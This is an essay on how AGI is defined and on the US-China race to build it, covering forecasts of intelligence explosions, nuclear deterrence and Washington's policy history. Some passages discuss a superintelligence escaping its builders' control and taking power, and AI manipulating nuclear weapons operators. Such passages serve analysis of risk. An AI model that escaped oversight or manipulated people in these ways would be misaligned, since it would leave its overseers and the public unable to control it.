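# The prospect of artificial general intelligence in US-China AI rivalry, and the uncertainty of its timing

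## What AGI means and who is trying to build it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Several American and Chinese companies say they are trying to build it, and many people in Washington believe that the first country to do so will gain lasting power. Whether they are right depends partly on how AGI is defined, and researchers, companies and governments disagree on that. According to *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, an explainer from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, there is no universally accepted test for AGI, so claims about it are hard to verify.

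The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security to describe machines that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed, but few people noticed. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently suggested the same term as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Goertzel and his circle wanted to distinguish general systems from narrow ones, and a general system need not be highly capable. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general.

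### Three definitions and one machine

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the best AI systems of 2026, can write proofs that a computer can check line by line, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary on its launch. But even systems that excel at complex tasks may invent citations and biographies, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Whether a model that does both is AGI depends on the definition, and three kinds of definition are in common use.

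Most definitions of AGI concern cognitive tasks, but they differ in the level of performance required. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, sets the bar at human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set it higher, at parity with the most competent humans on most tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult as the standard and score models against it. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a century of test results, and gave each ten points, so that a score of 100 represents AGI. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57 in total. It got all ten points for mathematics, four for retrieving what it knew (a category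 that includes hallucination, or confident invention) and none for storing new memories. They acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is a choice, and under this system a model could score 90 while still being unable to store new memories.

Burnell and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind, also list ten faculties but prefer to report a separate score for each rather than a single total. They propose giving the same unpublished tests to machines and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then plotting where each machine falls among the people in each faculty. They expect that a system below the human median in even one faculty will struggle with at least some real work.

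Other definitions of AGI are about jobs. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The charter's definition doesn't mention cost, so a machine that outperformed lawyers at fifty times their fee could count towards meeting it without replacing any lawyers. That machine wouldn't qualify as "Replacement AI", which must be cheaper than the people it displaces. A milder test, applied to one profession at a time, is whether a system can do a professional's work for no more than the professional's pay. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once used a cruder financial definition, under which AGI was AI that could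 generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

The remaining definition concerns only AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues also use the term "recursive AI" for AI that carries out the whole cycle of AI research and development without human input and produces markedly better systems. According to Huxiu, Anthropic has a related idea of AGI, based on how much AI speeds up research. This is a weaker condition, because a tool can make researchers much faster without replacing them.

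Here is how the model that proves theorems and invents facts fares:

| What counts as AGI | Does the model qualify? |
|---|---|
| Human level on a wide variety of cognitive tasks | Probably. Proofs, prose and code already make a wide variety. |
| A well-educated adult's level in every broad mental ability | No. Poor recall keeps the score under 100, however good the mathematics. |
| A professional's work for no more than the professional's pay | In mathematics, where a program checks the output for next to nothing. Hardly in law or medicine, where the client still pays someone to look up every reference. |
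| The whole of AI research, without people | Possibly. A wrong guess about a training method shows up when the experiment runs. |

So a system could automate AI research while still falling short of an educated adult in some respects, and a government that watched only for a machine with the full range of adult abilities might miss the most important event. It could just as easily make the opposite mistake and infer from the proofs that AI could replace a shopkeeper. Huxiu notes that Astra can work alone for about twelve hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. It also describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco on its own, fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests without scrutiny and lost $62,000 in four months. Forecast arrival dates also depend on wording, and survey respondents give quite different years for milestones that sound alike.

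### AGI and superintelligence

Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far beyond people in intelligence as people are beyond frogs or fieldmice. The pioneers of AGI expected it to lead to ASI. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. But many people now say AGI when they mean ASI, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained in the same article.

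Confusing AGI with superintelligence leads to serious mistakes in arguments about China. A machine that equals a capable professional would at first be a large addition to the workforce. Most scenarios in which one country comes to dominate all others depend on superintelligence, or on reaching it very quickly through an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and progress accelerates rapidly. Reasons to believe that AGI is close do not by themselves show that superintelligence is close too.

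### The claim that AGI has already arrived

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that human-level AI already exists. Their comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, starts from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and drops requirements that no individual person meets. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, general intelligence in their sense requires breadth across domains and strength within them, but it doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, or working the way a brain does.

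They sort the evidence into three levels. The first is literacy and adequate conversation, which includes passing the Turing test. (In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans.) The second includes olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. They argue that current models have reached the second level, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They do not think that inventing facts rules out general intelligence, because people also have false memories and assert them with confidence. By their standard, the theorem prover in the table is AGI.

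The usual reply is that this mistakes test results for intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, point out that benchmarks isolate narrow skills, that developers train towards them, and that models that score well on them often do worse when conditions change slightly. They also dispute the comparison with human error, and this objection seems to me the stronger one. In one study they cite, language models and people often agreed when rating the reliability of news sources, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models answered confidently.

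A professional can often tell when she is out of her depth, and colleagues can plan around that. The remarks on mathematics have held up less well. The three dismissed early AI solutions to Erdős problems, a long list of open questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős, as fast recombination of known techniques, but results later in 2026 made that point outdated.

In the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a different objection. He argued that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent, so good answers alone do not prove intelligence. That may be decisive in the philosophy of mind, but it hardly matters to a defence ministry, since a look-up table that designed good missiles would be as dangerous as a mind that did. A ministry would care a great deal, however, if the system were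 unreliable.

AI companies have joined the debate over whether AGI has arrived. At the launch of Astra on September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", and Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). Huxiu argues that the dispute itself proves AGI is not here, because a real arrival would end it. That does not follow, because people who define AGI differently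 can keep disagreeing about the same machine.

### The Chinese term

The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), is also ambiguous. It literally means "general artificial intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many tasks instead of one. When the 2026 five-year plan calls for exploring development paths for 通用人工智能, an English translator has to decide whether it means pursuing human-level machines or supporting general-purpose AI as ordinary industrial policy.

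William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at Georgetown University, have little doubt that the Chinese term means AGI. They told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that their team had read thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They add that Pei Wang, a colleague of Goertzel's, proposed the Chinese term for the same concept. A staged debate in the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025 included the opposing argument. After the Communist Party's leadership took up the term in 2023, an article in the party newspaper explained it by contrast with "specialised AI" and did not suggest that it meant machines that outthink people.

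Both can be right, since researchers may well treat the terms as equivalents while an official who signs a plan has a versatile chatbot in mind. A reader therefore cannot tell from the term alone what Beijing wants, and has to look for a stated target, such as human-level performance, or for money and chips to match such an aim. The English term is unreliable too. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* reports that Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, says most people use "AGI" simply to raise funds.

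### The labs, their chips and their weights

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. The main American labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok.

China's AI developers include start-ups and large internet companies. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which was its only funder as of early 2025. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, says, "Our destination is AGI." Moonshot (the Kimi models) and Zhipu (GLM) are start-ups that have raised money from Alibaba and others. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, also builds its own models, called Qwen. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors and the public that AGI was the ultimate goal. ChinaTalk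 quotes him describing AGI as AI able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities, and saying that wages make up half of world GDP. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot.

All of them need compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run models. The most advanced AI chips are American designs, so US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, affect access to compute. How much they limit China's compute is disputed. In ChinaTalk's debate, one participant blames the controls for the fact that China had no cluster of 100,000 chips at the time. The other replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 and spread them over small clusters, many of which were underused.

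Export controls on chips do not stop models from spreading between countries. If a developer releases an "open-weight" model, meaning it publishes the model's weights (the numbers set during training), anyone with enough chips can download, run and alter the model. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu have all released strong open-weight models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their best models.

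Between August 2025 and early June 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic set every new record on the capability index of Epoch AI, a research institute. In late 2026 those three still make the strongest public models. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the American leaders by some months.

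## The argument that the first country to build AGI gains lasting power

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. One of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, is an early and blunt argument for reaching AGI before China, and parts of Washington have since adopted it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument. He expects AI to become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains as machines with Nobel-level ability in many fields at once.

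The reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone can build AGI fairly soon.
2. AGI would bring its owner very large economic and military gains.
3. The first country to have it could keep those gains from its rivals.
4. A rival's victory would be much worse than one's own.
5. Therefore a country should try to be first.

Forecasters disagree about the first premise. The others do not depend on a date.

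In its strongest form, the argument is that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that it could dominate all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps its supporters expect. Automated research makes the lead in AI impossible to close, the leading country uses its AI to develop weapons, and it then uses those weapons, or the threat of them, to shut down every other AI programme. The paper also quotes Amodei's description of a gentler outcome, an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand indefinitely. That outcome requires a lasting lead in wealth and arms but no conquest, so AGI would have to do less to bring it about.

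### How much AGI would be worth

Aschenbrenner pictures superintelligence as billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, and he uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate the military advantage they might give. The American-led coalition and the Iraqi army were roughly equal in numbers, and the Iraqis had had time to dig in. But the coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. If AI compressed a century of military research into less than a decade, he argues, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

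In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a workforce of 100 million geniuses, with ten million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and so on. He suggests that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

Estimates of the economic gain vary widely. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year, and Amodei has suggested a sustained 10–20%. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the years from 2025 to 2045 and found that embracing AI agents could raise economic growth by 3.8 percentage points. Over a decade, a country growing at 20% a year would become about five times larger relative to a rival growing at 2%. If it grew only 3.8 points faster than the rival, it would become about 44% larger. The smaller gain would still be valuable, but it would not let one country dictate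 to another.

In both military comparisons, the stronger army already has its weapons and knows how to use them. A country with AGI would start with designs. CNAS makes this its main objection: building AGI would not automatically convert into geopolitical dominance, because the owner would still have to apply it to particular valuable tasks, at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes that might not work. It names five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance of power:

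- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the rest

The list includes risks as well as benefits for the country that builds AGI first. Losing control of the system could ruin that country, and mass unemployment could weaken its government.

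James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, explains why turning AGI into military power takes time in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Even if AGI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories, settle many small questions of production and policy, and train an army to fight with it. Those people have different goals and information they do not share, and greater intelligence does not remove these problems. Fearon concludes that the largest military gains may go to whichever country reorganises its defence industry best, which probably depends more on government than on AGI. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the same volume, assumes that major economies and militaries would need more than a few years to absorb the technology.

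Aschenbrenner answers that once AI solves robotics, robots can build the factories that build more robots, so the supply of workers no longer limits output. Some weapons also hardly need factories. Superhuman hacking might be enough to shut down an older military before anyone had built a new drone. The hacking argument is the stronger of the two, because software can be used as soon as it is finished, whereas the first robot factories have to be built at the speed of ordinary construction. But the effects of hacking wear off. Fearon points out that an attacker who disabled a nuclear-armed country's communications would have to follow up with physical strikes or overthrow its government before they recovered.

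### How a lead of months could become decisive

A country that is late to develop a technology usually still develops it. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, ending the American monopoly. In an interview with Amodei, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why China and America can't both have a "country of geniuses."

The argument usually relies on an intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The process would begin with AI taking over parts of AI research. In January 2026, according to Axios, AI was already doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. Faster research would produce the next model sooner, and that model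 would be better at research. The first lab to enter this loop would extend its lead while its rival was still working at human speed. It would then have a limited time to secure an advantage its rival could not undo.

Suppose one lab is six months behind another, and each new generation of AI lets a lab run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. If a new generation arrives every six months, the follower is always one generation behind and has half as many researchers as the leader.

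Suppose the automated researchers shorten the cycle. From month 0, the leader's next generation takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, then about three weeks. The cycle stops shrinking there because training runs and experiments take time no matter who plans them. The follower goes through the same sequence six months later.

| Month | Leader's generation | Follower's generation | Leader's advantage in researchers | Advantage if progress were constant |
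|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 16 times | 2 times |
| 15 | 10 | 3 | 128 times | 2 times |
| 18 | 14 | 6 | 256 times | 2 times |
| 24 | 22 | 14 | 256 times | 2 times |

The follower never falls more than six months behind. In month 24, it has what the leader had in month 18. But six months used to cover one generation and now covers eight. Once the pace settles, the gap in generations equals the head start divided by the time each generation takes.

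So acceleration makes a lead larger but not permanent. If AI stopped improving at generation 14, the leader would get there in month 18 and the follower would catch up in month 24. To gain lasting power, the leader would have to use those six months to stop its rival or slow it down.

### The mathematics of acceleration

Economists and AI researchers often model an intelligence explosion with one equation, in which *A* is some measure of AI capability:

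$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

If *r* is 1, capability grows exponentially. If *r* is above 1, capability reaches infinity on a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In one widely used version, *r* equals 1 + λ − β. Here λ is at most 1 and is lower the more researchers duplicate one another's work, while β is higher the faster good ideas become harder to find. This means *r* is above 1 when λ is larger than β. If capability actually grew this way, any head start would be enough, since the leader's capability would reach infinity while the follower's was still finite.

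In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, shows that this result depends on an unrealistic assumption. The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each gain fed back into research instantly. In reality, each round of improvement takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. If the generation time has a lower limit above zero, a lab can complete only finitely many rounds in a year, and each round adds only a finite amount, so capability never becomes infinite.

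A singularity requires generation times to shrink fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord uses an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

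Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times could fall that far. Designing a successor to today's best chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving the main stage of training takes months. AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but the gains from doing only that would soon run out. He finds it plausible that growth would start out exponential at human speed, accelerate as generation times fall, settle into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and then plateau. The limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data might cause that plateau well short of any limit on intelligence itself.

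This removes the infinity but barely helps the follower. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress every year, so a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace. He also expects AI-driven research to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, because it widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. The argument for being first therefore requires only that the time between AI generations become much shorter than the lead.

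The argument also depends on the right abilities improving, and Ord's paper gives more reason to doubt that they will. Having 256 times as many researchers is not the same as being 256 times as intelligent. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check. Ord warns that even unlimited computing power might not bring mastery of fields that lack a clean way to score an answer. A computer can score some problems in weapons design, but very few in predicting how a frightened government will behave.

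A government would also struggle to tell that an explosion was under way. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because whether one occurs depends on later growth. He suggests that labs should report their generation times. In month 9 of the example, the follower's spies would find a rival with four times as many researchers, but they could not tell from that number that three months later it would have sixteen times as many. CNAS divides the contest into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. It adds that these phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, in which case nobody would know for certain who was first.

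### Theft, copying and catching up

A lead in AI consists largely of ideas and files, and a rival can steal both. Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that security at American labs was so weak that China could steal the key algorithms, or the weights of a finished model, and start its own intelligence explosion. If China then took fewer precautions, it might even overtake the United States. In the two-lab example, a follower that stole the leader's weights in month 12 would immediately jump from generation 2 to generation 6.

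Mueller suggests that Beijing might plan to be a "fast follower", letting the United States build AGI first, obtaining the results through espionage and counting on putting them to better use. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first.

A country that steals model weights still needs chips to run them. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, puts China several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity, which is one reason he wants to block chip sales to it. If China had the same weights but fewer chips, it could run fewer automated researchers and would begin to fall behind again. Aschenbrenner was less confident that chips would hold China back. He thought it could make adequate ones in large numbers and add electricity generation faster than the United States. In a decade, China had added roughly as much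 generating capacity as the United States has in total. Theft would therefore not necessarily end an American lead, but it would make that lead depend on compute.

Ordinary economic competition might also close the gap. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a model for RAND to find out when it would. In the model, two economies compete, and one gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months in AI quality, AI adoption and hardware. The head start then fades, and feedbacks determine how the gap changes. The follower's imitation and investment close it, while learning from wider use and spending the extra income on more chips widen it.

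Sytsma ran the model with thousands of different settings. The two economies converged in about 20% of runs. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the head start and how quickly capital could move, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within twenty years. Of those extreme cases, 96% included an intelligence explosion.

These percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not probabilities. One setting controls whether a lead in AI quality reinforces itself. Sytsma drew its value uniformly from −0.30 to 0.5, and any positive value means an intelligence explosion, so five out of eight runs include one by assumption. If an explosion is unlikely, extreme results would be far less common.

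The comparisons between runs are more informative. Lengthening the head start from three months to two years widened the eventual gap, but the economies still converged in about 20% of runs. Whether a lead lasted depended on the strength of the feedbacks and hardly at all on the length of the head start. Sytsma also simulated a follower that slowed the leader's research and restricted its hardware once the leader's income reached five times its own. At full strength, these measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of cases with one. This suggests that a determined country could still recover from coming second if there is no explosion.

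### Nuclear weapons

Sytsma acknowledges that even a hundredfold advantage in income would not necessarily give a country the power to coerce others. Fearon argues that China's hundreds of nuclear weapons make coercing it a fundamentally different problem from coercing Iraq, which had none in 1991.

Before 1945, a country had to defeat an army before it could destroy the cities behind it, so the larger economy and the larger army usually decided who could conquer whom. A nuclear missile can destroy a city without the army being defeated first. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, and American pressure has not made it give them up. Fearon compares conflict between great powers before the bomb to wrestling, where strength decides, and conflict since then to an auction, where the side willing to run the greater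 risk can win. AGI would increase its owner's strength, which matters less in the second kind of conflict.

A country could escape this only by destroying all its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or stopping nearly every one from arriving. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do both. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones might sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

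Fearon replies that a disarming strike requires thousands of steps to go right at the first attempt, with no realistic rehearsal, so no machine could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender can also cheaply make a strike harder by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, using codes printed on paper, or keeping its submarines in inland waters such as Lake Baikal. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because bombs can be delivered in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A state could also smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities along drug-trafficking routes.

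Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would be enough to stop a country with powerful AI. He thinks the AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also let one country take over another through surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment when a nuclear threat would make sense. He accepts that all of this may be infeasible, but considers the stakes too high to rely on deterrence.

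Fearon's argument is stronger than Amodei's on the question of a deliberate attack. Amodei lists methods that might work, but a leader who ordered a first strike would need near-certainty that all of them would work together, and would lose cities if one submarine survived. The propaganda threat is harder to dismiss because the defender would have no target to strike. Fearon grants that near-universal mind control would defeat deterrence, but he considers it fanciful and expects AI propaganda to make people more divided and distrustful, as social media already has.

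Fearon's argument has two limits. Countermeasures take time to build, so they protect a country that prepared early far better than one that starts in month 15 of a rival's intelligence explosion. They also don't protect countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that the first country to exploit AGI on the battlefield might seize or hold territory that no nuclear power considers vital, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. The first country to build AGI could therefore gain considerable power over China's neighbours even if it gained none over China.

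### Whether a rival's victory would be worse

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both fear a Chinese victory mainly because AI could free a dictatorship from depending on people. Every dictator so far has needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order or join a coup, whereas robots programmed to obey would do neither. AI could also read a whole population's messages and pick out the disloyal before they organised. Amodei notes that China's government already uses AI surveillance, including against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. A regime with much better tools might never fall. Aschenbrenner does not claim to know the right values, but he trusts democracies because they leave room to correct mistakes.

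The same tools would tempt any government. Amodei's list of dangers puts the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies second, with AI companies, including his own, further down. An automated army could be run by so few people that the usual checks might fail, and in some democracies those checks are already eroding. Amadori and colleagues doubt that the winner of an AI race could count on remaining stable at home. Fearon goes further, arguing that if AGI gave its owner godlike powers, racing to get them would make little sense, because nobody could hold even their own government to account for how it used them.

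Amodei proposes arming democracies with AI while limiting how they use it at home, including a ban on using it for mass surveillance and mass propaganda. These limits would have to be in force before a democracy wins the race, because nobody could impose them afterwards.

This premise also does not fully support the conclusion. If the danger is a rival who alone has powerful AI, having AI of about the same strength removes most of it. Amodei says that defence against AI weapons depends on a balance of power in AI. He wants more than a balance because an intelligence explosion could upset it, and because each autocracy within it could still repress its own people. Without an explosion, the case for keeping up with China is therefore much stronger than the case for beating it.

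Officials in Beijing can also make this argument for China. The physicist Max Tegmark describes a camp among people concerned with AI safety who believe that superintelligence is inevitable, so their own group had better build it. Any group can use the same reasoning. Whether a country should act on the argument also depends on the dangers of racing.

### A winner that nobody controls

The argument assumes that the country that builds AGI will also control it. Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as the main disagreement between people who expect the first builder to dominate and people who expect AI to cause human extinction. The two groups largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state that controlled superintelligence might place itself above all other states, but that a superintelligence that escaped control might take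 that position instead. It would then matter little which country had built it.

Aschenbrenner takes this risk seriously and treats it as another reason to be well ahead. A lab that leads by two years, rather than two months, has time to stop and check whether it can trust its systems. He says safety might require a pause of, for example, six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. If the leader in the two-lab example paused for that long in month 12, the follower would catch up with it at generation 6 in month 18. America could use its present lead of some months to pause or to gain a decisive advantage, but not to do both.

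## How American labs and Washington came to speak of a race with China

Americans were talking about an AI race with China years before AGI became part of the discussion. In a race, strictly speaking, each side speeds up because it believes the other is trying to arrive first. American officials and executives use the word more loosely, for contests over weapons, market share and AGI, and have used it to justify contradictory policies.

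In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy news site Transformer, describes how quickly American technology and defence companies seized on the plan. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about the misuse of its users' data, he warned that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead.

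Sam Altman of OpenAI was early to bring AGI into talk of a race with China. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, he told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a reference to the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

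### The chip controls of October 2022

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that America was not prepared for Chinese competition in AI. It asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on both the equipment and the most advanced chips.

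OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, so the controls cannot have been a reaction to it. A few people who already took advanced AI seriously did much to bring them about. Transformer, drawing on reporting by *Wired*, names Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford, along with Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House advisers. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, policymakers in Washington began by worrying about the misuse of advanced AI in general. During 2021 and 2022 they came to worry that China in particular might misuse it, and might also reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages" from it. If that account is right, Washington acted on the argument for reaching AGI first before it had settled what advantages that would bring.

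Transformer reports that officials formed more definite beliefs after ChatGPT's release. They came to think that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. In January 2025, as Biden's team prepared to leave office, Axios reported that all its background conversations with senior officials had returned to the subject of China. According to the longer passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, the officials talked about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but described every move as calculated to stop China "beating us to the AI punch".

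That is good evidence that rivalry with China dominated their thinking, but weaker evidence about AGI, which the passage doesn't mention. The officials were also speaking to journalists when they had a record to defend.

### A "Manhattan Project-like program"

On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Altman had said China was doing the same. The proposal was the first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve commissioners voted for. They also wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others.

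The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition conflated AGI with something close to superintelligence. Congress could have spent the money and got AGI without changing the balance of power much.

One of the twelve commissioners, Jacob Helberg, has also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large Pentagon contracts, and later became an under secretary of state. Axios (2025) interviewed two other commissioners about the proposal the following February. It observed that both parties were keen to outcompete China, and that neither Congress nor the new administration planned to regulate AI much.

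### The race under Trump

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The next day Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and sells to the Pentagon, took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post*. It read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code beneath the message linked to a letter with a five-point plan for winning.

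DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of Trump's inauguration. R1 matched recent American models such as OpenAI's o1, and people in Washington took it as support for policies they already favoured. Trump called it a "wake-up call". David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said it showed that Trump was right to scrap Biden's order, which had "hamstrung" American companies. Amodei cited it as a reason to further restrict China's access to chips, but also argued that R1 was roughly what existing trends would predict. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, concluded that if China had caught up, both countries had more reason to cooperate.

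In July 2025 the White House published its strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*. The title page reads "Winning the Race", and the introduction, signed by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They compare the contest to the space race, but the prize they describe is as much commercial as military: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". Building one machine first would not win that contest. They also argue that the supply of models is no longer necessarily the main bottleneck, because large organisations, in healthcare for instance, have been slow to adopt them.

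The commission had wanted a national programme, but the Action Plan relies on "private-sector-led innovation" and asks the government to remove regulations, discourage restrictive state laws and speed up permits for data centres and power plants. In its summary of the plan, the White House says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. Export controls remain, and according to Defense One (2025) the plan calls for advanced chips to carry features that verify their location, so that smugglers can't secretly move them to China.

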